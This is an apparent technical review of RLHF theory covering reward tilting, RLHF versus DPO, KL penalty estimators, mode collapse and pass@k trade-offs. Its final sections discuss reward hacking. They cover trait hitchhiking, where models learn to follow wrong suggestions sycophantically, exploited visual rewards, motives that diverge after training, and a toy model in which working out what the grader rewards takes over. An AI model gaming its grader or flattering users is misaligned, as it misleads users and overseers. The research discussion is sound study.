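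For RLHF, this deals well with the ambiguity about shaping, because the tilted policy depends only on each answer's total reward relative to other answers to the same prompt. But it doesn't correct a false model of choice, which gets those totals wrong, and a strong tilt magnifies the error. The exponential model overrated driving by 0.69. At β = 1, that error doubles the odds of driving, which happens to match the commuter's choices while both buses run. If a developer tilts toward the same fitted reward at β = 0.1, the error multiplies the odds by 1,024.

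## Does learning a separate reward improve on direct fitting?

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) cites academic, industrial and open-source comparisons in which RLHF, which fits a reward model first and then trains a policy on it, did better than DPO, which fits a policy directly to people's preference judgements. Information theory seems to favour DPO, though. By the data processing inequality, a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the judgements it was fitted to. Scoring new answers with that model adds no information about those preferences, because no person has judged the new answers.

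### When RLHF and DPO must agree

Swamy and colleagues first prove that under ideal conditions both methods end at the same policy. Without the base model and with β = 1, every policy π defines a reward, r(y) = log π(y). If the reward model can represent exactly the log-probabilities of the policies the policy network can represent, then fitting a reward model and fitting a policy to the comparisons minimize the same loss over the same set of functions. Both therefore find the same function, log π̂. The second stage of RLHF looks for the soft-optimal policy for this reward, which is proportional to exp(log π̂(y)) and so equals π̂.

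With a base model, the best DPO policy's log-ratios to π₀ equal the fitted reward r̂ up to a constant for each prompt, so tilting π₀ by exp(r̂) gives the same policy. With or without a base model, the theorem assumes matching function classes, exact optimisation in both stages, and a policy network that can represent the best of all possible policies. It doesn't require many comparisons or good coverage of the possible answers.

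For simplicity, the proof assumes that the best fit is unique. If several rewards fit equally well, it shows only that RLHF and DPO have the same set of optima. If people had compared only A and B in the three-answer example, any reward for C would fit. A reward of 0 for C gives A, B and C tilted probabilities of 0.49, 0.48 and 0.03, while a reward of 2 gives 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21. The policy a method reaches depends on how its network generalizes from A and B to C. Real comparisons cover a tiny fraction of possible answers, so the two methods can reach quite different policies without contradicting the theorem.

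### A controlled comparison on summaries

To find out where the ideal conditions fail, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using about 93,000 comparisons. Each reward model started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint as the policy and learned from the same comparisons. It differed from the policy only in its last layer, which gave one score for a whole summary instead of token probabilities.

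They also used DPO as the optimiser in both methods, so a difference between DPO and PPO can't explain the results. In the two-stage version, online DPO, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post and the reward model ranked them. DPO then trained the policy on the highest- and lowest-ranked summaries as if a person had compared them.

With GPT-4o as the judge, online DPO's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher than ordinary DPO's in runs that varied the amount of preference data. A round of online DPO also improved a policy that ordinary DPO had already trained on all the comparisons, with no new human data. The improvement wasn't limited to GPT-4o's judgments, because the likelihood of the comparisons with a KL penalty improved too. Ordinary DPO had evidently not found the best policy even by that measure.

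Swamy and colleagues considered five explanations and found evidence against each as a full account.

| Possible explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Feedback on the policy's own answers is worth more | The feedback comes from a reward model that learned from the old comparisons, so it adds no information about people |
| DPO does not keep the policy close enough to the base model | Both methods used the same regulariser, and in earlier work an added KL penalty did not fully close the gap |
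| Extra samples make the optimisation easier | Adding prompts, which nearly tripled the online training set, barely changed the win rate |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | Online DPO still improved the DPO policy when all the comparisons came from one model's summaries |
| Reward models generalise better to unfamiliar answers | They did, but they were also more accurate on familiar ones, which itself needs explaining |

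The argument in the first row is weaker than it looks, because samples that add no information can still help a learner with limited computing power use the information it has. The test with extra prompts addresses this possibility, but on only one task. Swamy and colleagues say these factors are hard to rule out conclusively.

### Is checking simpler than writing?

They favour the explanation that a good summary is easier to recognise than to write, just as it is easier to check a route through a maze than to walk the maze. Checking a route only requires seeing that it reaches the goal without passing through a wall, while walking the maze requires knowing which way to turn in every cell. They suppose that neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, even when large enough to represent complicated ones. If so, a reward model can find a simple reward from limited data, and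 the second stage of training only has to consider policies that are optimal for simple rewards, whereas DPO has to search all policies.

This is compatible with the exact correspondence between rewards and policies, because converting a reward into a policy is much harder than converting a policy into soft values. For each token, DPO has to learn a log-ratio that depends on everything that could follow. Swamy and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood over only the policies that are optimal for simple rewards would match RLHF, provided the policy network can represent the tilt exactly and the fitted policy's own reward is simple. They know of no practical way to impose that restriction except by learning a reward first.

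In support of the hypothesis, reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as larger ones. Swamy and colleagues then tested tasks where online training should lose its advantage. With two-word summaries, which take almost no planning to write, online DPO improved the win rate by at most about one percentage point. It gave no improvement when the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a human-written reference summary. Checking a summary is hard in that case because it requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knows the reference can copy it. A second pass of ordinary DPO raised the ROUGE-L score slightly, so there was still room to improve.

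Both tests also changed other things. Limiting summaries to two words leaves less room for one to be better than another. ROUGE-L scores depend on a reference summary that the reward model doesn't have for a new post, so the model probably ranks summaries poorly. Any theory in which the benefit comes from an accurate reward model would therefore predict the same result. The hypothesis also implies that the gap would vanish with unlimited comparisons, but in these experiments it stayed roughly constant as the amount of data increased.

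### Why implicit rewards generalise differently

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, dispute part of this account. They ask why DPO's implicit reward often ranks answers less accurately than an explicit reward model with the same starting network, data and loss. If this happened because an implicit reward model has to learn to write answers as well as check them, it should rank answers poorly wherever writing is much harder than checking.

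Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but computer scientists widely believe that finding one is hard. An implicit reward model based on Pythia-1B told correct routes from incorrect ones in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model, but it produced no correct routes when asked to write them.

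This is possible because a log-ratio measures change from the base model. A policy can score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin δ without raising the total probability of correct answers by more than a factor of exp(δ/β). If that probability starts at one in a million and δ/β is 2, it can remain below one in 100,000.

Their own explanation is that implicit rewards, which are sums of log-ratios for specific tokens, depend too much on particular words. An explicit reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole answer. Answers with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, so raising the score of one also raises the scores of its paraphrases.

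Suppose people prefer the answer "Yes" to "No", each a single token, and training leaves the model's internal representations fixed. The difference between the two implicit rewards depends only on the logits of those two tokens, since the normalising sum cancels. Training therefore changes only the output weights for "Yes" and "No". The implicit rewards for "Sure" and "Nope" start equal, because the policy starts as the base model, and they stay equal. Razin and colleagues prove that under these conditions an implicit reward model is right exactly half the time on pairs of unseen tokens, while an explicit reward model can rank them correctly if the representations are well organised.

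With longer answers, an implicit reward model can do worse than chance, because raising the probability of one token can lower the rewards of answers that use a synonym. Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer four ways of agreeing with a statement over four ways of disagreeing. Both kinds ranked those answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time.

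Larger tests used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the average share of pairs that each kind of reward model ranked correctly.

| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar chat data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
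| Maths | Similar maths data | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths in a different form | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit models were clearly better only when models trained on chat had to judge maths and code. Razin and colleagues don't explain why. They did rule out two other possible causes of the implicit models' general weakness, the influence of half-finished answers on the score and the subtraction of the base model's log-probability.

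These results undercut the claim that explicit reward models rank answers more accurately because writing an answer is harder than checking one. As Razin and colleagues acknowledge, the results don't refute the claim that this difference in difficulty explains why RLHF produces better policies. The model in the cycle test could recognise correct answers but never wrote one. Word-level cues also don't readily explain why the gap disappeared for two-word summaries, since the theorem about unseen tokens concerns the shortest possible answers.

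### Later evidence on scale

*Aletheia* (2026) compares ways to train models that judge code, using rewards that a program can check. It reports that when the models had to pick the best of several candidates, DPO trailed GRPO, an online reinforcement learning algorithm, by 23.27 points at 1.5 billion parameters and 6.65 points at 14 billion. This is stronger evidence for online training than for learned rewards, because the program gives each new sample a true score, which a reward model can't do. Online training made no noticeable difference to how well models of 7 to 14 billion parameters generalised from easy to hard problems.

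The quality of the checker also matters more than the summarisation results suggest. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter model had little success learning to judge its own answers, and using it as the reward did not improve the policy. The same training raised a 32-billion-parameter model's judging accuracy by 10%. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), which trains writing on pairwise judgements, the win rate over the base model rose from 54.6% at 0.6 billion parameters to 75.2% at 14 billion. That fits the idea that larger models are further ahead at checking than at writing, but these win rates can't show whether DPO would have done as well with the same judgements.

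### Supervised fine-tuning as inverse reinforcement learning

Demonstrations raise the same question, because supervised fine-tuning already fits an implicit reward to them, as DPO does to comparisons. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, also reach this conclusion by matching the policy to the demonstrator with a KL penalty. They notice that the base model's log-probability is a constant in the resulting loss, so it doesn't affect the gradient or keep the policy near the base model. They therefore lower the learning rate. In the best case, this raised the win rate on an instruction-following test from 15.6% to 21.5% after a further stage of DPO. The gain is useful, but one could recommend a lower learning rate without any theory of rewards.

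Adding the model's own answers as bad examples doesn't necessarily help either. SPIN, for example, treats each demonstration as preferred to an answer the model has just written. Swamy and colleagues prove that with a linear loss, the term for the model's own answers has an average gradient of zero, because the policy's probabilities always add up to one. On average, SPIN then makes the same updates as supervised fine-tuning.

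The usual argument for going beyond direct fitting is that errors compound. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) reviews the standard bounds. If a policy errs at a rate ε in situations from the demonstrations, its expected number of errors over T steps can grow as T²ε. Training on the situations the policy itself reaches reduces this to Tε, but that guarantee requires the demonstrator to supply the right action in each one.

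*Learn from What We HAVE* (2025), a robotics paper, motivates learning a checker with a theorem that has a similar limitation. When n demonstrations come from experts with varied styles, an imitator's loss of reward shrinks no faster than 1/√n, while a learned checker's error shrinks as 1/n. But the checker learns from rewards recorded in the data, which ordinary demonstrations don't include.

### Adding a penalty to maximum likelihood

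Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adapted inverse soft-Q learning, which computes rewards from a Q-function, to language models. With a particular choice of divergence, its loss for each demonstrated token becomes

−log π(a|s) + λ [V(s) + log π(a|s) − γ V(s′)]²

Here s is the text so far, a is the next token and s′ is the text with a added. The first term is the usual supervised fine-tuning loss. The bracket is the token's inferred reward in units of λ, so the second term penalises large inferred rewards. Since V(s) + log π(a|s) is the token's logit, the penalty pulls the logit toward the discounted soft value of s′. Setting λ = 0 recovers maximum likelihood.

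It is less clear how this penalty changes the solution. Adding a constant to all the logits at one step changes V but not the policy. With one demonstration per prompt and a separate set of logits for every partial text, one could choose these constants to make the penalty zero for any policy. Any benefit must therefore come from how the penalty affects a network that shares weights across texts.

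In practice there was a benefit. Wulfmeier and colleagues fine-tuned T5 models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters on news summaries (XSUM) and school maths problems (GSM8k), and a PaLM 2 model on maths, Reddit summaries and English-to-German translation. Task performance improved slightly over maximum likelihood, most clearly in maths. Diversity, measured by how little a model's outputs resembled one another, improved more. On small subsets of the news data, models trained with the penalty did not get worse from overfitting, as those trained by maximum likelihood did.

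Training without sampling from the model achieved nearly all of the improvement in task performance. Adding online samples mainly increased diversity. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest that a model that can only append text gains little from training on its own errors because it can't go back and correct them. For the T5 models, each update took 4% to 44% longer than with maximum likelihood, excluding sampling time.

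The inferred rewards also correlated somewhat with output quality. For Reddit summaries, the rank correlation between total reward and ROUGE-1, another measure of word overlap, was 0.64, compared with −0.05 for rewards from maximum likelihood. The correlation with a standard quality score for translation was 0.43, but the correlation with correctness on maths problems was only 0.17. These figures come from runs with some online samples, which Wulfmeier and colleagues found important for consistent correlations.

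### A reward from a model's own logits

If supervised training on text already fits a reward, a developer might be able to use that reward without collecting any preferences. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, take the logits of a language model as Q-values and subtract the soft value of the next state. They prove that this is a solution of the offline form of inverse soft-Q learning, because next-token prediction maximises the same likelihood. When one sums over an answer, the values cancel in pairs and leave

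r(y) = α log π̂(y) + a constant for the prompt

where π̂ is the language model and α is the temperature of its logits. An answer's reward is therefore just its log-probability on a different scale.

This measures quality only if the people who wrote the training text were soft-optimal for the true reward, with a uniform base model. Li and colleagues assume this and use it to bound the error in predicted preferences by αHε/2, where H is the length of the answer and ε is the largest error in any token's log-probability. At α = 1 and 500 tokens, the bound is uninformative once ε passes 0.004. The assumption is also doubtful for text from the web, where a common answer may be wrong. In the three-answer example, A has the highest log-probability under the base model but the lowest reward.

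Li and colleagues also prove that training on this reward improves the upper bound on the policy's loss from one that grows with H² to one that grows with H. A better upper bound doesn't prove that the trained policy is better. The training tilts π̂ by its own log-probability at temperature β, which gives a policy proportional to π̂(y) raised to the power 1 + α/β. With α = β, the example's probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 become 0.88, 0.11 and 0.005. This makes likely answers likelier, which helps only if they were already good. Li and colleagues warn that the training could amplify a model's biases, and they show that repeating it brings no further gain.

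On RM-Bench, a test of reward models, this reward picked the better answer 70.2% of the time on average, against 70.1% for the best of the trained reward models compared. It scored higher than that model on chat (84.7% against 69.5%) but lower on maths, code and safety. The logits came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been through preference training, so the result doesn't show that next-token prediction alone produces such a reward.

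Li and colleagues also used the method to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and its average score on five maths benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8. They compare the trained model only with the untrained one. Sun and van der Schaar point to studies in which even spurious rewards significantly improved maths scores, apparently by teaching models a better answer format. Li and colleagues' example fits that explanation, since the untrained model drifted into nonsense and Python code while the trained one gave a short, clear solution. A run with random rewards would help to separate the effect of the learned reward from that of a better answer format.

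### Choosing between the two methods

Sun and van der Schaar give three reasons to learn explicit rewards for language models. People can compare answers more easily than they can write ideal ones, rewards let a model discover reasoning that no demonstration contains, and a reward model can filter answers after training. These are good reasons not to rely on demonstrations alone, but weaker arguments against DPO, which also learns from comparisons. The main example of discovered reasoning, DeepSeek-R1, learned from rewards that check whether an answer is correct. These checks add new information about each sample, so the puzzle about information doesn't arise. An implicit reward can also filter answers. Swamy and colleagues improved a DPO policy's summaries by filtering them with a DPO reward, although an explicit reward model ranked the summaries better.

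The case for a separate reward therefore rests mainly on its accuracy and on the results of training against it. Sun and van der Schaar conclude that PPO with an explicit reward can outperform DPO after careful tuning, while DPO is more stable, needs less tuning and tends to be less prone to over-optimisation. A developer can check accuracy before running reinforcement learning by fitting both kinds of reward to the same comparisons and testing them on held-out comparisons. In the summarisation experiments, the kind of reward that did better on this test was also better at picking the best of many new summaries. The test should include paraphrased answers and unfamiliar subjects, because in Razin and colleagues' chat experiments the explicit rewards were more accurate on paraphrases and the implicit ones were more accurate on maths and code.

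## Does training reach the tilted distribution?

The tilted policy maximises the penalised objective J, but a training run takes a limited number of noisy steps and may not reach it. Nobody can check this directly, because they would have to compare probabilities over every possible answer. Developers can measure the average reward and the KL divergence from the base model, and the theory predicts how the two are related.

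### The square-root test

Suppose that the rewards of the base model's answers to a prompt follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Completing the square in the tilted density shows that tilting moves the mean to μ + σ²/β and leaves σ unchanged, which gives the relation mentioned earlier:

gain in reward = σ √(2 KL)

No policy can gain more for the same divergence. J(π) is at most β log Z, which is μ + σ²/(2β) here, so a policy's gain is at most β KL + σ²/(2β) for every β. This bound is tightest at β = σ/√(2 KL), where it is again σ √(2 KL). A policy that gains less than this has moved away from the base model in ways that don't raise the reward.

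In 2022, Bai and colleagues saw a nearly linear relation between reward and the square root of the KL in RLHF runs, which Korbak and colleagues left unexplained. The relation fits this formula but is weak evidence that training follows the tilted distributions. At the start of any smooth run, the reward changes in proportion to the distance moved and the KL in proportion to the square of that distance, so even an inefficient run looks linear at first.

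The slope is more informative. Early in training, dividing it by σ√2 gives the correlation, across the base model's answers, between an answer's reward and the change in its log-probability. This correlation is 1 for an exact tilt. One has to measure σ within prompts, because the policy can't gain from some prompts having higher rewards than others.

The test is also approximate, because real rewards aren't normally distributed. In the three-answer example, σ is 0.57 and the formula predicts gains of 0.41 at β = 1 and 0.85 at β = 0.5, but the actual gains are 0.46 and 1.03. With a pass-or-fail reward, the curve must flatten because the reward can't rise once every answer passes.

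### A narrow policy or a narrow target

Fine-tuned models often give less varied answers than their base models. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that a policy's flexibility affects whether minimising the reverse KL makes it settle on one peak of the target and ignore the others, which is the usual explanation for the lost variety. When the researchers fitted a single bell curve to a target with two peaks, minimising the reverse KL put the curve on one peak, while minimising the forward KL spread it over both. Minimising either divergence recovered both peaks once every option had its own adjustable probability.

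They therefore put most of the blame on the target. If two answers are equally likely under the base model and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001, a common setting, the tilted policy makes the better one about 10⁴³ times as likely. If their rewards are equal, as for two correct answers to a maths problem, they keep their base-model odds at any β, so lowering the temperature never helps the rarer one. When the rarer answer has the higher reward, the two are equally likely at exactly one temperature:

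β = [r(y₂) − r(y₁)] / [log π₀(y₁) − log π₀(y₂)]

In a simulation where this formula gave 0.132, the preferred answer switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10, as predicted.

Their main experiment with a language model fits this account less well. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for both. Across several temperatures and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed onto a single answer, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. Because the rewards were equal, the tilted policy would have kept the base model's odds between the two answers. Complete collapse onto 1 would therefore be optimal only if the base model almost never wrote 2, and collapse onto 2 can't be optimal. These runs seem not to have reached the tilted policy, even though that policy also favours 1.

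GX-Chen and colleagues propose a remedy that changes the target. Their method picks z, the most likely answer under the base model among those that score above a threshold, and gives every other answer y above the threshold the reward r(z) + β log [π₀(z)/π₀(y)]. This exactly cancels the differences in base-model probability among these answers. In the three-answer example at β = 1, with B and C above the threshold, each gets a probability of 0.33, so the target no longer reflects that C is better than B.

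With this change, many runs on the 1-or-2 task produced both numbers about equally often. On creative questions, a Qwen3-1.7B model trained this way gave 4.1 to 4.6 functionally distinct answers on average, compared with 3.9 to 4.0 for standard methods. It also scored higher on a reward model not used in training. A measure of variety in meaning did not improve.

### How a KL penalty can vanish

Computing the KL divergence over all answers is infeasible, so training estimates it from samples. The simplest estimator, K1, is the log-ratio log [π(y)/π₀(y)] of a sampled answer. Its average over the policy's own answers is exactly the KL divergence, and it may seem natural to add this average to the training loss and let software differentiate it. But the software treats the sampled answers as fixed. Since π₀ doesn't depend on the weights being trained, the expected gradient is

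Σ π(y) ∇ log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇1 = 0

The logged value of the penalty is correct, but on average the penalty doesn't pull the policy toward the base model, so raising β only adds noise. The missing part of the gradient comes from the policy's influence on which answers are sampled. Ziegler and colleagues included it by subtracting β times the log-ratio from the reward and treating the result as a fixed score.

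*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared K1 with a second estimator, K3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ, where ρ = π₀/π for a sampled token. K3 has the same average as K1 but usually less noise. For any unbiased estimator, the gradients from placing it in the loss and in the reward add up to the correct reverse KL gradient. With K3, the loss part is the gradient of a forward KL computed token by token, so the reward part must be the reverse KL gradient minus the forward one. Used alone, the reward part therefore rewards the policy for increasing the forward KL from the base model, which grows without limit as the policy stops giving answers that the base model gives.

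Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition maths problems with each version, at values of β from 0.05 to 1.

| Estimator and placement | Average gradient of the penalty | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Reverse KL, as intended | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| K3 in the loss | Forward KL, token by token | Stable |
| K3 in the reward | Reverse KL minus forward KL | Partial or complete collapse |

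GRPO, the algorithm behind much recent work on reasoning, popularised K3 in the loss. With that penalty it has a different target from the tilted policy. For a single choice, GX-Chen and colleagues show that expected reward minus β times the forward KL is highest at

π(y) = β π₀(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where the constant Λ makes the probabilities add up to one. In the three-answer example at β = 1, this gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.33, 0.22 and 0.44, against 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21 for the exponential tilt.

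K1 in the reward also produced better models than K3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, the average relative improvement for Qwen was 6% on maths and 19% on university science questions. For Llama, it was 16% on maths and 4% on science. With either version, accuracy was higher when β was lower, which suggests that the penalty mostly lowered accuracy on these tasks.

The penalty helped more when the model generating answers was several updates behind the model being trained, as it is in most large runs. None of the four versions gives the correct gradient in that setting, but K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss both kept Qwen3-4B stable on an arithmetic puzzle where training without a penalty was unstable.

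Some developers now seem to omit the KL penalty, though others may use it. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, whose reinforcement learning used over 100 million sampled attempts. For training on reasoning, coding and tool use, it describes a GRPO-style method with a penalty for long answers and a judge that cancels rewards earned by cheating. KL divergence appears in that account only as a diagnostic of the mismatch between the model that generates attempts and the model being trained, with a median of 0.00022 nats per token.

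### Training without a penalty

Without a penalty, the only optimum is a policy that always earns the highest reward, but a run that stops early can still end at a moderate tilt. Suppose that training changes the probability of each answer according to

dπ(y)/dt = π(y) [r(y) − r̄]

where r̄ is the policy's current average reward. Biologists call this the replicator equation and use it to describe how types with different reproductive success spread through a population. Dividing by π(y) gives d log π(y)/dt = r(y) − r̄. Since r̄ is the same for every answer, integrating from time 0 gives

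π_t(y) = π₀(y) exp(t r(y)) / Z_t

This is the tilted policy with β = 1/t. In the three-answer example, the run passes through the β = 1 policy at t = 1 and the β = 0.5 policy at t = 2.

Adding a KL penalty doesn't change the path. Replacing r(y) with r(y) − β log [π(y)/π₀(y)] and solving again changes the factor multiplying r(y) in the exponent to (1 − exp(−βt))/β, which grows like t at first and levels off at 1/β. Under these dynamics, stopping early and penalising KL therefore give the same set of policies. A run with normally distributed rewards would also move along the square-root line, which would explain the relation Bai and colleagues saw.

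Yinuo Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, proves that the growing tilt is exact for mirror descent and natural policy gradient, which measure the size of an update by the change in the policy rather than in its parameters. The result also assumes a fixed reward, exact averages instead of samples, and probabilities that can change independently of one another. *SIFR* (2026) shows a similar effect in image generators. If each round of training multiplies the density of an image by its reward, then k rounds multiply the density by the k-th power of the reward.

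Ordinary policy gradient takes a different path. Geodesic, an alignment research group, analysed a toy policy with one adjustable logit per action. The gradient changes each logit at the rate π(y)[r(y) − r̄], with an extra factor of π(y) because the policy samples likelier actions more often. For two actions with the same reward, the log-odds then change at the rate

d/dt log [π(y₁)/π(y₂)] = [r − r̄] [π(y₁) − π(y₂)]

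so whichever action starts out likelier keeps pulling ahead. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities 0.3 and 0.1, and the rest goes to a wrong answer. A tilt would keep the odds between the correct answers at 3 to 1. Under the plain gradient they reach 8 to 1 when accuracy is 90% and 24 to 1 when it is 99%, and they go on growing.

With a finite number of samples, the probabilities of even two equally likely actions drift apart, because the action sampled more often early on by chance gets reinforced. Larger batches and lower learning rates weaken this effect. Together, the two effects could explain why the runs on the 1-or-2 task usually collapsed onto 1 but sometimes onto 2. Geodesic cautions that a toy model doesn't prove that large language models behave this way, since their answers share weights.

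*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to the objective itself. According to the paper, a KL term only opposes the pressure toward collapse and needs careful tuning. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, so that the policy ends up choosing outcomes in proportion to their reward. In the three-answer example, the probabilities would be 0, 1/3 and 2/3. As with the forward-KL method, the average of the rescaled reward is the same for every policy, so the algorithm has to hold the divisor fixed when it computes the gradient.

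Details of the algorithm also affect how much entropy the policy keeps. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability. Raising the upper limit from 20% to 28% made entropy rise instead of collapse. In another run, they added an entropy bonus whenever entropy fell below its level before training. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a maths competition, kept improving and became higher than in the run without the bonus, so the model didn't have to give up variety to become more accurate.

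Beam's training also did not narrow its output distribution uniformly. The average negative log-probability of its sampled tokens rose from 0.37 to 0.50 nats over the run. It fell from 0.25 to 0.06 for tokens in the final answer and rose slightly for tokens in the reasoning. The mix of tasks changed five times during training, so these figures don't come from a single tilt toward a fixed reward.

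### The price of single-try gains

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a program to check each answer. Models trained this way usually solve more problems than their base models on the first try (pass@1). But the base models often catch up and overtake them on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds, when k is large.

Yinuo Liu's October 2026 paper derives this reversal from the growing tilt. In its model, a policy is a set of weights on solution strategies that all prompts share, and training tilts the weights by each strategy's average success. Suppose strategy 1 solves 80% of prompts and strategy 2 solves only the other 20%. Shifting weight from strategy 2 to strategy 1 raises average success but makes that 20% harder to solve.

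| Policy | Weight on strategy 1 | Success in one try | Success in ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.70 | 62% | 99% |
| Tilt at t = 4 | 0.96 | 78% | 86% |
| Highest average success | 1.00 | 80% | 80% |
| Highest average log-probability of success | 0.80 | 68% | 98% |

The general theorem is that if each strategy is the only way to solve some prompts, any update that raises pass@1 lowers the success rate on at least one prompt. Such a loss is unavoidable exactly when every prompt can be given a positive weight so that all strategies have the same weighted success. For the base model to have higher pass@k than the trained model at large k, success must also fall on the hardest prompts, which happens if only strategies with below-average success can solve them. Requiring that no prompt's success rate falls prevents the base model from overtaking the trained one, but if each strategy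 is the only way to solve some prompts, it also prevents any gain in pass@1.

Yinuo Liu concludes that reinforcement learning can't widen the range of problems a model can solve. This conclusion depends on the assumption that strategies are exclusive. In one of the paper's counterexamples, each of three strategies is the best on its own prompt, but the third is nearly as good on the other two prompts. Moving weight to the third strategy raises average success without making any prompt harder. The theorem also doesn't apply if each prompt has an independent policy. The paper's numerical checks use synthetic cases, so they confirm the mathematics but can't show whether strategies in a real model are exclusive.

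Developers can also choose a different trade-off by changing the objective. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the expansion

log p = −Σ (1 − p)ᵏ / k

where p is the probability of solving a prompt, the sum runs over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and (1 − p)ᵏ is the chance that k tries all fail. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term. Maximising log p includes success in many tries, and it multiplies the gradient of each prompt by 1/p, so hard prompts count for more. The last row of the table shows the optimum for the two strategies. It still lowers success on the second group of prompts, from 30% to 20% per try, as the theorem requires, but it gives up much less success in ten tries.

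In practice, one averages the gradient over the successful samples only, instead of dividing by the total number of samples. With N samples, this optimises the first N terms of the sum. On maths problems, given a perfect checker, the resulting models needed up to 20 times fewer tries at test time than GRPO models to reach the same success rate.

### Tracking traits that the reward ignores

The replicator equation also applies to traits that the reward doesn't measure. Let s(y) be the amount of some trait, such as flattery, in an answer y. As the tilt grows, the average of s changes at a rate equal to the covariance of s and r under the current policy. A trait therefore spreads if it is more common in high-reward answers, whether or not it helped to earn the reward.

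Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, published in November, derive a version that holds for any update. Let ω(y) be the factor by which an update multiplies the probability of answer y. As long as the update gives no probability to answers that had none,

change in average trait = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

This is the Price equation, which George Price introduced in 1970 to describe natural selection. The second term is zero if the same text always gets the same trait score.

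Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct was trained on multiple-choice arithmetic with another person's suggested answer in the prompt. The reward depended only on correctness. When the suggestions had been right at least half the time during training, the trained models followed almost every wrong suggestion. When they had been right 10% or 25% of the time, wrong suggestions had almost no effect by the end of training. With four options, a suggestion that is right 25% of the time carries no information, so the models learned to follow suggestions only where doing so increased the reward.

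The Price equation's estimate of the final change was within 0.033 of the measured one. In a second experiment, on 15 internal features of a larger model, predicted and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98. Because the equation is an identity, these results mainly show that the covariance can be estimated accurately from samples, and they are weak tests of a theory. Computing ω requires the probabilities after the update, so Soubki and colleagues describe the method as accounting, not forecasting.

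The tilt would allow a forecast because it replaces ω with a known function of the reward. *CriticHack* (2026) tests this on robot policies fine-tuned with learned visual rewards. To first order, the tilt predicts that an outcome becomes more common if its average reward under the initial policy is above the overall average. On a drawer task, the gap between these two averages had a correlation of 0.80 with the measured change in how often the robot handled the wrong object. A standard measure of how well the reward separated successes from wrong-object outcomes correlated with that change at only 0.10. The prediction is only approximate when training updates the whole network, because fine-tuning then also creates behaviour that the initial policy lacked.

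To forecast how fast a trait will spread, we also need to fit a constant to a real run, because the theory doesn't determine how many training steps correspond to one unit of t. A strong test would be to check whether a constant fitted to one run works for another run.

This kind of forecast depends on how common each trait is before training, and the reward may not distinguish between traits that matter a great deal. For example, Geodesic describes two motives that produce the same behaviour during training but different behaviour afterwards. All the runs in its toy model earned reward at the same rate, but the motive that came to dominate depended on the starting mix.

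*Physics of RL* uses another toy model to propose that more varied training makes reasoning about how to get reward more likely to take over. The shared-strategy tilt suggests one way this could happen. With N equally common kinds of task, a habit that works on only one kind succeeds on at most 1/N of tasks on average, while a strategy of working out what the grader rewards could succeed on all of them. At t = 20, a strategy that always succeeds gains a factor of e¹⁸, about 66 million, over a habit that works on one task in ten, enough to overcome a starting disadvantage of a million to one.

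## Sampling from the tilted distribution without retraining

Statisticians usually sample from a posterior with Monte Carlo methods, which need only unnormalised probabilities, rather than train a new model to imitate it. For a tilted policy, the unnormalised probability of an answer y is π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β), which anyone with the base model and the reward can compute without knowing the normalising constant Z. In *Agentic Monte Carlo*, Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026) argue from this that KL-penalised reinforcement learning is just one way to approximate a posterior, so other ways should also work. Because sampling doesn't change the model's weights, a developer can change the reward from one answer to the next or steer a model that is available only through an API.

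### Rejection sampling

The simplest method draws an answer y from the base model and accepts it with probability

exp((r(y) − M)/β)

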